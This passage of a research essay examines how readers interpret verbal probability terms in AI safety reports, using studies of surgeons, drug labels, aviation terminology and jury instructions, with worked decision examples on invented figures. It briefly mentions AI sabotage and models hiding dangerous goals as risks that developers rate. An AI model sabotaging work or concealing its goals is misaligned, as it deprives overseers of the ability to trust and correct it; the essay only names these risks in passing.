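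The most informative figure in the last column is the one for individual readings of "likely", because it does not depend on the most extreme answers. In a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom, cited in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), half of the answers fell between 55% and 85%. About a quarter of readers therefore took "likely" to mean 55% or less, and about a quarter took it to mean 85% or more. The participants were political forecasters, who are closer to the readers of a risk report than students or patients are. According to Budescu and Wallsten, the forecasters disagreed more about most phrases when they read them in passages from their own organisation's reports.

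These readings also differ from how people in AI have used the words. In Anthropic's employee survey, "unlikely" meant anything below 50%, and METR proposed "very unlikely" for anything below 1%. An executive who saw only the words would probably take "unlikely" to mean about 18% and "very unlikely" to mean about 10%.

### Assuming that others read the phrase the same way

In an experiment published in 1985, Budescu and Wallsten had 32 psychology graduate students and faculty members interpret the same phrases. Each person's interpretations were fairly consistent from one occasion to the next, but they varied far more between people. Some participants ranked phrases in opposite orders, so the disagreement did not come only from how they used the percentage scale. Such disagreement would matter less if people knew about it, because they would ask each other what they meant.

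People who use "unlikely" consistently have little reason to suspect that a colleague uses it differently. Budescu and Wallsten warned of a possible "illusion of communication", in which writer and reader wrongly believe they have understood each other. A team might write "unlikely" to mean 30%, and an executive might read it as 5% and approve the system, without either noticing the misunderstanding.

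The 1985 experiment is better evidence that people disagree about what the phrases mean than that they fail to realise it. Vogel and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Brun and Teigen as finding that most people don't realise the phrases are ambiguous or that others interpret them differently. People may be partly aware of this, though. Wallsten and Budescu report a study in which people allowed a phrase a wider range of meanings when somebody else had chosen it than when they had chosen it themselves.

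The same review describes a more systematic error found in two studies, in which people who received a forecast in words generally took it to mean a probability closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. If this holds for safety reports, when a team writes "very unlikely" to mean a 3% chance, readers will tend to assume the chance is higher.

### Do stable averages make the words good enough?

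The average number that readers attach to a phrase hardly changes from one study to another, which is one argument that the words work well enough. The average for "likely" was 72% among English speakers in 1967 and 75% among Dutch speakers in 2018. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, by Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, found almost the same medians for 12 expressions among doctors, medical students and other professionals. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) still describes the interpretations as stable across populations and contexts. Some researchers now treat the averages almost as definitions. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the averages from Vogel and colleagues to match a language model's level of confidence to a phrase.

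The averages vary between studies and between languages. When Kong and colleagues compared seven of their expressions with an earlier study, the expressions ranked in the same order but their numbers differed. In the health studies, the average for "likely" ranged from 66% to 94%. Willems and colleagues also cite comparisons in which average readings differed between English phrases and their French, German and Chinese translations.

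Even a perfectly stable average would not show that readers agree, because high and low readings cancel out, and they cancel more completely in larger groups. Suppose that readings of "unlikely" have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure). The average of 100 readers then has a standard error of 15 ÷ √100, or 1.5 points, so two surveys of that size will usually agree to within about four points. But the difference between two individual readers has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21 points.

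Suppose 100 officials read the same report, which calls a harm "unlikely". Fifty take this to mean 5% and fifty take it to mean 31%. The average is 18%, as in the health studies, but none of the officials thinks the risk is 18%. If each would approve a system only when its risk is below 10%, half would approve this one and half would block it. In reality only one official decides, so her reading is not averaged with the others, and the outcome depends on who has the job.

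Averages are more useful for predicting how a typical member of a large audience will understand a phrase. A single decision depends more on how often one reader understands what one writer meant. Budescu and Wallsten tested something close to this by having forecasters describe the chances in lotteries and other participants bid based on the descriptions. In about half of the cases, the bidder thought the forecaster's phrase suited the intended probability better than any other phrase that forecaster had used. Budescu and Wallsten considered this a remarkable success, given how many different phrases the forecasters chose. The standard was demanding, since a second-best phrase can still give roughly the right idea, but half is a poor rate for a decision about whether to release a dangerous system.

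Most readers will understand that a "likely" event probably will happen and an "unlikely" one probably won't, and some decisions require no more than that. But if approval depends on whether the risk is 5% or 30%, the executive needs to ask the writer which they mean, because sensible people use "unlikely" for both.

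## Why does the same phrase mean different things in different sentences?

The number a reader attaches to a phrase depends partly on the rest of the sentence. The same person may read "a slight chance" as one probability when a doctor is discussing an upset stomach and another when the doctor is discussing skin cancer. Researchers have linked such shifts to how common the event seems, how bad it would be, whether the phrase draws attention to the event happening or not happening, and what the reader already believes. Most of the experiments used forecasts about health or the weather. None concerned AI, so applying their findings to AI safety reports requires inference.

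### How common the event seems

The base rate of an event is how often it happens in general. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, ran two experiments on whether base rates change how people understand vague forecasts. In one, professional weather forecasters read medical scenarios. Wallsten and Budescu report that the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% on average when it referred to a footballer's twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, which is very common, and 18% when it referred to life-threatening effects from a flu shot, which are rare. The US National Weather Service allows "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30, 40 or 50%, but the forecasters did not carry this definition over to medicine.

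Ankles and flu shots differ in more than their base rates, so the researchers also gave students matched forecasts on the same subject. These differed only in how probable the event was beforehand, as judged by a separate group. For example, students took "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains to mean a higher probability in December than in October. Their answers looked like an average of what the phrase usually means and the base rate:

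reading = w × usual meaning + (1 − w) × base rate

Here w is the weight the reader gives to the phrase. Suppose a reader takes "likely" on its own to mean 72% and gives it a weight of 0.7 (an invented figure). Then "rain is likely" means about 68% to her in a city where it rains on 60% of days, and 51% in a desert where it rains on 2% of days.

Base rates strongly affected how people read neutral terms such as "possible" and high terms such as "usually", but had much less effect on how they read low terms such as "rarely". Safety reports mostly use low terms in their main conclusions. If the pattern carries over, a reader's idea of the base rate should affect their reading of "very unlikely to hide its goals" less than their reading of "we cannot rule out", which is close in meaning to "possible", when a report uses it about some harm.

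The base rate still has some influence on how people interpret a probability given as a number. Patt and Schrag's *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes a 1999 experiment by Windschitl and Weber, who told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. People tended to choose phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" if they thought the destination was Calcutta, and phrases such as "quite unlikely" if they thought it was Honolulu. When later asked to recall the percentage, the Calcutta group remembered higher numbers.

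AI catastrophes have no track record, so readers have no base rate to start from. A reader who reasons that nothing of the kind has ever happened will start near zero, which should lower the probability she takes any phrase to mean. One who thinks of the many cyberattacks that already happen each year may start much higher. The wording of the claim could influence which comparison comes to mind. "A cyberattack is possible" would probably suggest a higher number than "a catastrophic loss of control is possible", even if the developer meant the same probability by both.

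### How bad the outcome would be

*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) examines whether an event's severity, as well as its base rate, affects how people interpret probability phrases. Participants estimated the probability a doctor had in mind when using phrases such as "slight chance" about conditions ranging from warts to skin cancer. Severity is hard to isolate in medicine because serious illnesses are generally rarer than mild ones. *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) explains how the study separated the two. Most people gave "slight chance" a higher number for stomach trouble than for skin cancer, apparently because stomach trouble is much more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either condition gave the higher number for skin cancer. Severity therefore raised people's estimates,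 but for most people the difference in base rates hid this effect.

Patt and Schrag report that in the same study, once participants believed that the base rates were equal, the numbers they gave rose with severity up to a point and then fell as the conditions became life-threatening. If so, severity might have little effect on how people interpret phrases about the worst outcomes, or might even lower the numbers they give. Another study, which Wallsten and Budescu cite, found no effect of severity. Cancer patients interpreted phrases about the side effects of blood transfusions similarly whether the side effect was illness or death. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rate explained.

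Patt and Schrag's experiment gave the opposite result to the usual one. They divided 152 science undergraduates at Boston University equally among four versions of a survey. In two versions, students watched a weather forecast that called an event "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a probability range for it. The most common choice was 1–10% for a devastating hurricane and 10–33% for early snow flurries. In the other two, students played the forecaster, knew the probability was 10%, and chose a phrase for it. They tended to choose stronger phrases for the hurricane than for the snow. Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the likelihood of grave events and that listeners expect this and discount it.

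The students may instead have given lower readings for the hurricane because they thought a hurricane near Boston was rarer than September snow flurries. The scenarios gave no base rate for either event. Studies that controlled for base rates have mostly found higher readings for more serious events. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, cites three such studies, including one by Harris and Corner (2011).

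On this evidence, an executive would probably take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability because an AI catastrophe would be severe, and a lower one because it seems rare. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, though rarity usually was for skin cancer. An AI catastrophe could be far worse than anything in these experiments, and if the severity effect does weaken or reverse for deadly events, it would be wrong to assume that people interpret the word most cautiously when the harm is gravest.

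### Tact, or the cost of underestimating?

The severity effect has two main explanations, which have different implications for safety reports. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) argues that the effect comes from politeness. People often use words like "possibly" to soften bad news rather than to express doubt. Someone who tells a colleague "you are possibly mistaken" may be quite sure of it. A listener who thinks a doctor is being tactful will therefore assume the true probability is higher than the word suggests, and the worse the news, the more reason the doctor has to be tactful.

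A study asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop insomnia soon, and likewise for deafness. The sample left out anyone who thought insomnia was worse than deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so base rates should not have affected the answers much. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether the doctor was unsure or was breaking the news tactfully.

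| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Best-fitting probability, all participants | 59% | 67% |
| Best-fitting probability, those who thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Best-fitting probability, those who thought the doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |

The severity effect was eight percentage points, which is small compared with the disagreement between individuals. The change in how people understood the doctor's purpose can explain nearly all of this effect. If only 17% of participants had thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, and each group's readings had stayed the same, the average for deafness would have been 0.83 × 55 + 0.17 × 74, or about 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the readings were nearly identical,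 at 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

This is good evidence for the politeness account, but participants sorted themselves into these groups. Someone who already thought the doctor meant that deafness was very likely might have decided afterwards that he was being tactful. The experiment also tested only one word, and Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspect that people are less likely to hear "probable" as polite.

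Weber offers a different explanation, based on the consequences of being wrong. A patient who underestimates a risk of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die, whereas one who overestimates it loses little more than some time and peace of mind. Weber suggests that people start from what a phrase usually means and then imagine other values it could have. When underestimating would be harmful, they imagine more of the higher values, so their final estimate is higher.

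Weber supports this with a similar pattern in judgements of price. In an experiment published in 1979, Birnbaum and Stegner gave people several estimates of a used car's value and asked for its true value. People told to act for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and people told to act for the seller gave more weight to the high ones. Weber illustrates the model with estimates of $2,300 and $1,800. Someone who weights the first at 0.7 and the second at 0.3, based on the sources' expertise, arrives at $2,150. If the person's role then moves that figure by a quarter of the $500 gap between the estimates, a buyer judges the car to be worth $2,025 and a seller $2,275.

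Politeness cannot explain every effect of severity, because severity also matters when nobody is speaking. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, showed people an event's probability in an unambiguous display. If the event was controllable, people judged it more likely when it would be harmful than when it would be neutral. This fits Weber's account, since an estimate of a controllable event can affect what someone does about it. But if the consequences of underestimating fully explained the effect of severity, the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure should also have given a higher number for deafness. The two explanations are compatible, and each may apply in some settings.

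Under the politeness account, how readers interpret a phrase in a safety report would depend on who is writing to whom. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people hedged more when speaking to someone of higher status, such as a manager, and when the consequences were serious. Both conditions apply when a technical team reports a possible catastrophe to its chief executive. An executive who suspects the team of softening bad news would read "possible" as meaning a higher probability than usual. An official might do the same if she suspects a developer of playing down its product's risks out of self-interest rather than tact.

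Readers can also fail to notice that a writer is being tactful. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, describes a study in which people had to tell a friend that his stocks had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare his feelings were more likely to call this "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform him were more likely to call it "evenly probable". When speakers soften their words like this, listeners can think a severe event is less probable than a mild one. An executive who takes her team's softened wording literally could make the same mistake.

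If Weber is right, readers with different responsibilities should interpret the same words differently. A regulator who would be blamed for a disaster has more to lose by underestimating the risk, so she should tend to read a phrase as meaning a higher probability. An executive whose company loses customers with every month of delay may worry more about overestimating the risk and tend to read it as a lower one. Nobody appears to have tested this with people in these jobs, but Weber's theory does predict lower estimates when overestimating is the worse mistake.

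### "Very low" and "not negligible"

Teigen and Brun's studies of directionality showed that two phrases can suggest about the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. A phrase with positive directionality, such as "a small chance", draws attention to the event happening, while one with negative directionality, such as "unlikely", draws attention to it not happening. Readers would naturally complete "There is a small chance of an attack, because..." with a reason why an attack might happen, but "An attack is unlikely, because..." with a reason why it might not.

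Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment in which people were more likely to recommend a medical treatment when a positive phrase described its chance of working than when a negative phrase did. They did so even though they thought the positive phrase best fitted a lower probability, so the direction of the phrase influenced them more than the number it suggested. In another study, about harmful climate-related events, people took more precautions when the phrase was positive, and so raised more false alarms.

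Listeners also use the direction of a phrase to guess whether the speaker had expected a higher or lower probability. They don't make this guess when the speaker gives a single number.

Readers may have a higher number in mind when they see "low but not negligible risk" than when they see "very low risk", because the first phrase drops "very". The phrases also seem to differ in direction. "The risk is very low" seems to prompt readers to think of reasons why the system is safe, while "the risk is not negligible" prompts reasons why something could go wrong. If the results on treatments and climate carry over, an executive who reads "not negligible" would be more inclined to ask for extra safeguards or delay a release, even if she would give the same percentage for both phrases. Nobody seems to have tested either phrase, and the direction of "very low risk" is especially uncertain because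 "there is a very low risk of an attack" affirms that some risk exists, much as "a small chance" does.

This could matter for Anthropic's February 2026 ratings of automated research ("very low") and sabotage ("very low but not negligible"). Even if both ratings meant the same level of risk, an official dividing a limited oversight budget between these threats might have given more to sabotage simply because its rating ended by drawing attention to the danger.

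Writers also have a reputational reason to prefer positive phrases for risks they consider small. Dhami and Mandel report that when an improbable event happened, people who had said there was a "small chance" of it lost less credibility than people who had called it "doubtful". A developer that wrote "not negligible" would probably look better after an accident than one that wrote only "very low". A developer may therefore add "not negligible" partly to protect its reputation, and a reader cannot tell from the phrase alone whether it did.

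### What the reader already believes

Climate reports are a useful comparison for AI safety reports because their readers disagree, often along political lines, about the danger. Budescu, Por and Broomell found in 2012 that people's interpretations of probability phrases in statements by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change varied with their politics and attitudes to climate change.

The base-rate experiments suggest that readers may average the usual meaning of a phrase with how probable the event already seems to them. If so, two people with different beliefs about the event will take different probabilities from the same sentence. This would also help explain why the political forecasters in Beyth-Marom's study disagreed more about most phrases in context than in isolation. Wallsten and Budescu report the same result for college students.

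Such differences could be large for AI catastrophe. Suppose that before opening the report, one official thinks the chance of a catastrophic harm is 1% and another thinks it is 40%. Both take "possible" on its own to mean 43%, the average in the health studies, and both give the phrase a weight of 0.7. The first will read "this harm is possible" as about 30% and the second as about 42%. Suppose also that both take "very unlikely" on its own to mean 10% and give it a weight of 0.9, since base rates have less effect on low terms. They will then read it as about 9% and 13%. The weights are invented, but the direction follows from the experiments. Each official's reading moves towards what she already thought, so the report brings their estimates less close together than its author might hope.

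A reader may also understand a phrase correctly and not believe it. Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked what probability the doctor had in mind, not what probability the patient would accept. An official might realise that a developer means about 3% by "very unlikely" but still think the chance is 20%, because she distrusts the company or finds its argument implausible. Better evidence might change her mind, but a clearer phrase would not. A clearer phrase would help if she had taken "very unlikely" to mean 20%. Someone who asks her only how risky she thinks the system is cannot tell whether she misunderstood the phrase or disbelieved it.

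Dhami and Mandel report that people who were good with numbers changed their interpretation of probability phrases less when the subject changed. An engineer who checks a summary before it goes to the board may therefore interpret its probability phrases more consistently than the board members will.

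## Can words convey very small risks?

For a harm that could kill thousands of people, chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 call for different decisions, but many writers would call both "very unlikely". The average readings from the earlier experiments give little guidance on risks this small, because they are well above this range. On average, people put "very unlikely" at about 10%, and even "impossible" at 1% or more.

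Stronger adverbs don't help much. If "unlikely" means 18% and each added "very" halves the figure, as the first one roughly does, a writer would need about seventeen of them to reach 1 in 1,000,000. Writers instead switch to words such as "extremely" or "negligible", and readers have to guess how much smaller a risk the writer means.

### Surgeons and laypeople

Surgeons often have to tell patients about small risks. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022) looked for phrases that ear, nose and throat surgeons and their patients would understand in the same way, and concluded that a suitable set probably doesn't exist (*An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist*).

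Researchers first asked 49 surgeons in specialist training in and around London how they described risks. Most (57%) said they mainly used words, and 35% said they mainly used numbers. Together they listed 84 expressions, 56 of which came from only one surgeon each. The most common was "rare", which two-thirds of the surgeons listed.

Next, 44 surgeons from the same training programme and 60 laypeople recruited online gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of what each of the ten most popular expressions meant. The laypeople imagined that they were about to have surgery. The laypeople's best estimates were higher than the surgeons' for all ten expressions. Their ranges for the low-probability expressions were also much wider, as these median widths show.

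| Expression | Surgeons' range | Laypeople's range |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely rare | 0.1 points | 2 points |
| Very rare | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| Rare | 1.5 points | 5 points |
| Unlikely | 3 points | 10 points |
| Likely | 30 points | 15 points |

About half of the laypeople accepted "extremely rare" for a risk of 1 in 50, since a range two percentage points wide has to reach at least 2%. About 14% of the answers were missing or unusable, and 22 of the 104 participants gave at least one answer out of order, such as a lowest estimate higher than their best estimate. The difference between surgeons and laypeople remained when the researchers left those 22 out.

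In the last study, the researchers reversed the task by showing 100 other laypeople ten probabilities and asking for a phrase to describe each. The probabilities were close to what the surgeons had meant by their expressions: 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 60%. Of the 94 people whose answers were usable, only 14 gave ten different phrases. The median number of different phrases was seven.

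They also disagreed about which phrase to use for each risk. Agreement was highest at 0.5%, which 26 people called "unlikely". But 18 people used "unlikely" for 10% and 17 used it for 0.1%, a risk 100 times smaller. Only three people did both, so the overlap came mostly from different people using the same word for different risks. At 20%, nine people wrote "likely" and nine "unlikely".

Harris and colleagues planned to test an improved vocabulary in a fourth study, but dropped it because the laypeople had not supplied one. They acknowledge that patients may not need ten levels, since the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 may almost never change a patient's decision. That is plausible for one person considering one operation, but much less so for an official considering an AI system that could harm thousands, because even a small difference in probability can mean many expected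 deaths. The participants also had to invent their phrases on the spot. A careful report writer could surely find ten different phrases, but they would be useful only if readers attached the right numbers to them.

### What drug labels mean and what patients understand

The European Union has tried to solve this problem by officially defining five words for the frequency of side effects. The table compares these definitions with the average interpretations that Andreadis and colleagues found among laypeople in health studies.

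| Term | Official meaning | Average lay reading | Range of individual readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | More than 10% | 60% | 5–100% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 10–100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 0–90% |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 0–80% |
| Very rare | Up to 0.01% | – | – |

On average, people take "rare" to mean a risk at least 100 times as high as its official definition. In two studies with a total of 1,053 participants, about 70% of answers fell outside the official ranges, and errors were more common for the rarer categories.

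In a 2004 study, Berry, Knapp, Raynor and colleagues tested these terms by asking 120 heart patients taking statins about side effects. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients who read "rare" estimated the risk at 18% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who read the equivalent number. For "common", the averages were 34.2% and 8.1%. Even the 2.1% estimate is more than twenty times the top of the official range for "rare". *Words or numbers?*, a 2014 meta-analysis, likewise found that only 9% to 50% of people given a number stated the risk correctly.

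Patients also depart from the official meanings when they choose the words themselves. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants picked one of the five terms for each of several frequencies. For 1 in 4,000, 24% chose the official term, "rare", and 34% chose "uncommon". For 1 in 200, 29% chose the official term, "uncommon", and 45% chose "common".

People also have trouble telling the rarest categories apart. *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?* reports a survey of 1,003 adults in England. In the survey, 8.1% thought they would be likely or very likely to get an "uncommon" side effect, compared with 5.8% for a "rare" one and 4.1% for a "very rare" one. Officially, an "uncommon" side effect is at least ten times as frequent as a "very rare" one.

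Patients usually overestimate these risks when they are described in words, which errs on the side of caution. But some people take "rare" to mean 0%, and an official who read a developer's phrase that way would approve a system too easily.

Official scales can use conflicting terms for the same risk. A 12% risk is "very common" on a European drug label but "unlikely" on the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where that word covers 0–33%. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0–1%, so it doesn't distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000,000.

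### "Extremely improbable" in aviation

Aircraft engineers successfully use words for very small probabilities. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines four terms for how often a failure may occur on a large aircraft and matches each to a severity. The probabilities assigned to these terms are orders of magnitude rather than sharp limits.

| Term | Average probability per flight hour | Worst failure allowed at this level |
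|---|---|---|
| Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Minor: slightly more work for the crew |
| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Major: significantly smaller safety margins |
| Extremely remote | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries |
| Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion or less | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft |

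Besides giving numbers, the FAA defines a "probable" failure as one that engineers expect at least once in the life of each aircraft, and an "extremely improbable" failure as one they do not expect in the combined lives of all aircraft of that type. Laypeople take "probable" to mean about 70%, but the FAA can use it for a failure that happens at most once in 1,000 hours because an aircraft flies for so many hours. If an airliner flies 60,000 hours before it retires (an invented figure), a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour should happen about six times. A fleet of 1,000 such airliners would fly 60 million hours, so a failure with a probability of 1 in 1 billion per hour should happen 0.06 times.

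The figure of 1 in 1 billion comes from accident rates in the 1970s. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that there were roughly four accidents per million flying hours then, and about 10% of them involved aircraft systems. That makes four system-related accidents per 10 million hours, and the industry aimed for less than one. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, if a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each one's share of that target is 1 in 1 billion per hour.

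The vocabulary works because its users can look up each term rather than rely on its ordinary meaning. The FAA wrote the guidance for manufacturers, regulators and its own engineers, and European regulators use matching terms. The terms also come with other requirements. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part. A calculation of 1 in 1 billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen, and manufacturers should justify their data and assumptions. An engineer who reads "extremely improbable" therefore knows roughly what number it stands for and what work should support it.

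An outsider knows neither the number that defines "extremely improbable" in aviation nor that it is per flight hour. The terms on European drug labels also have official definitions, but most patients have never seen them and interpret the terms by ordinary usage. None of these studies tested aviation terms on laypeople, but in the surgical study the most popular phrase for a risk of 0.01% was "extremely unlikely". An executive who took "extremely improbable" to mean 0.01% would overestimate the risk by a factor of 100,000, even if she knew that the figure was per flight hour.

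AI developers could not simply adopt the aviation terms. The FAA intends its numbers only for "statistically controllable" causes of failure, and engineers can often estimate how frequently those failures occur from the records of similar parts. Nobody has comparable records of AI models hiding dangerous goals, so a developer that called that risk "extremely improbable" would imply that it had evidence it lacks.

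### A "very low" risk to 10,000 lives

Suppose a developer reports a "very low" risk that its system will cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people in the next year. An official can approve the release as it stands, require extra monitoring that costs $4 million and halves the risk, or postpone the release for a year, which costs $200 million and removes the risk for that year. She is willing to spend up to $10 million to prevent each expected death. These figures are invented.

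The expected loss is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of deaths.

| Her reading of "very low" | Expected deaths | Value of removing the risk | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $1 billion | Postpone |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $10 million | Require monitoring |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | $100,000 | Approve as it stands |

At a risk of 1 in 100, monitoring would prevent 50 expected deaths and postponing would prevent 100. Preventing the additional 50 is worth $500 million to her and costs an extra $196 million, so she postpones. At 1 in 10,000, monitoring would prevent half an expected death, which is worth $5 million to her and costs $4 million, so she monitors. At 1 in 1,000,000, monitoring would be worth only $50,000, so she does neither.

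All of these readings are reasonable. METR suggested using "very unlikely" for chances below 1%, and a list of terms for surgical risk, described below, puts "very low" at 1 in 10,000. An aviation engineer might think even 1 in 1,000,000 is rather high for such a phrase.

If the official isn't sure what the developer meant, her decision should depend mostly on the highest plausible reading. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer meant 1 in 1,000,000 and a 10% chance that it meant 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 100, or about 10. That is about a thousand times the 0.01 deaths she would expect if she were sure it meant 1 in 1,000,000, and easily enough to justify the monitoring.

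She may also reject expected loss and instead set a limit on the probability of any large disaster. Even the lowest of the three readings of "very low" is ten times Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million per year, so under that limit she would have to refuse approval on any of them.

### What "negligible" adds

Readers disagree about "negligible" at least as much as they do about "very low", even though it seems to mean a smaller risk. In *The numerical translation of verbal probability expressions by patients and clinicians*, Wiles, Duffy and Neill (2020) asked 290 patients and 57 clinicians what percentage they would attach to various phrases about a major complication of surgery. The median for "negligible risk" was 5% among patients and 0% among clinicians, while for "low risk" it was 10% among patients and 1% among clinicians.

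A registry entry for what appears to be the same study, Veeva's *verbal probability expressions in peri operative risk*, gives estimated values of 1 in 10,000 for "very low" and 1 in 1,000,000 for "negligible". By that estimate, the typical patient's reading of "negligible" was 50,000 times too high. The answer format may explain some of that gap, since people who have to answer in percentages rarely write 0.0001%. But the laypeople in the surgical study could answer in any format, including "1 in 10,000", and still gave higher figures than the surgeons.

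These values give very different meanings to "very low but not negligible", which Anthropic has used for several of its ratings. On the registry's scale, it would mean about 1 in 10,000. For the typical patient, it would have to fall between "negligible" at 5% and "low" at 10%. Readers can therefore infer from "not negligible" that the risk is above some minimum, but they have to decide for themselves what that minimum is.

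Calling a risk "negligible" also expresses a judgement that people can reasonably ignore it, which depends on the harm as well as the probability. Most people would ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of a sprained ankle, but few officials would ignore the same chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, which amounts to one expected death. A reader who sees "not negligible" mainly learns that the developer thinks the risk should count in the decision, but not how much.

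Harris and colleagues recommend making it clear when a label is meant to evaluate a risk, so that readers don't mistake the label for a probability. A developer that considers a risk too small to justify more safeguards could say so directly, name the harm, and estimate its probability separately.

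## What do readers take from "firmly convinced" and other statements of conviction?

A developer that writes "we are firmly convinced that the safeguards will hold" is describing its staff's beliefs, whereas "it is nearly certain that the safeguards will hold" is a claim about the safeguards themselves. If the safeguards had only a 60% chance of holding, the claim of near certainty would be false, but the statement of conviction would still be true if the staff were sincere. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves what the staff's conviction implies about the safeguards.

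Most people would probably read "nearly certain" as roughly 85–95%, but "firmly convinced" may not stand for a number. The philosophical work *On believing and being convinced* treats conviction as a state distinct from belief and degrees of confidence, although a person can be more or less convinced. "Firmly" might describe how hard it would be to change the authors' minds rather than how probable they think the claim is.

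How much a reader should infer from someone's conviction depends on how easily that person is convinced. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that a system is safe enough. She also thinks that teams like this one become firmly convinced of safety in 95% of cases where the system is safe enough and 30% of cases where it isn't. By Bayes' rule, this team's conviction should raise her estimate to (0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 93%. But if commercial pressure leads such teams to become convinced in 90% of the unsafe cases too, her estimate should rise only to about 81%. These figures are invented, and a real official would rarely have such figures.

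AI developers' published conclusions contain milder statements of conviction than "firmly convinced", such as "we believe" and "reasonably confident". Researchers have studied "firmly convinced" mainly in American courts.

### Firmly convinced jurors

In US criminal trials, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but not beyond all possible doubt. Some judges explain this using the phrase "firmly convinced". *Reasonable Doubt—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes proof that "leaves you firmly convinced the defendant is guilty". Minutes from the Colorado Judicial Branch show that a committee unanimously adopted the same standard. The committee also voted five to one to contrast "firmly convinced" with a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty, which gives jurors some idea of what should stop them from being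 convinced.

Jurors hear both sides, have to be convinced themselves, and decide the case. In a safety report, the people who are convinced work for the company that wants to release the system. Their statement is more like a prosecutor telling the jury that he is firmly convinced of the defendant's guilt, which jurors should not treat as proof. Jury experiments can therefore suggest how much certainty people associate with the phrase, but not how much they trust someone else who uses it.

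In 1996, Horowitz and Kirkpatrick had 80 mock juries of six people listen to actors performing a murder trial. In one version the evidence of guilt was strong, and in the other it favoured acquittal. Each jury heard either no definition of reasonable doubt or one of four, based on the phrases "firmly convinced", "moral certainty", "real doubt" and a belief that does not waver. Before and after deliberating, jurors reported how certain of guilt they would need to be to convict.

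*Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* (Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, 2015) reports that the "firmly convinced" instruction produced the strictest standard of proof at both stages and in both versions of the trial. Juries that heard it also spent a larger share of their discussion on the evidence, and their verdicts tended to fit the evidence. But Horowitz and Kirkpatrick concluded that none of the instructions, including this one, made jurors strict enough.

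Jurors also set themselves a lower standard of proof when the case against the defendant was weak, although the law sets the same standard for every case. If technical teams do something similar, they will need less evidence to become "firmly convinced" when little is available, and the phrase will be least reliable for new kinds of risk, where evidence is scarce.

Later results were less favourable to the phrase. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Koch and Devine in which mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts after hearing "firmly convinced" than after hearing no definition, so the phrase does not seem to have made them stricter. Mueller-Johnson, Dhami and Lundrigan (2017), *Effects of Judicial Instructions and Juror Characteristics*, found that members of the public who heard the phrase reported understanding the standard better than those who heard no definition, but were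 no more confident about applying it. An executive may likewise think she understands "firmly convinced" but be unable to say what the developer commits to by using it.

The same study found that people disagreed less about what the standard meant when it used "sure", the UK wording. However, Dhami and colleagues had earlier reported that an unpublished manuscript with the same title found more disagreement with "sure", so it would be unwise to rely much on this result.

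Small changes in the certainty a judge demands can also affect verdicts. In an experiment by Kerr and colleagues, described by Temple Law School, some mock jurors heard that they need not be "absolutely sure" of guilt, and others that they must acquit unless they were "sure and certain". The second group convicted less often.

### How sure is convinced?

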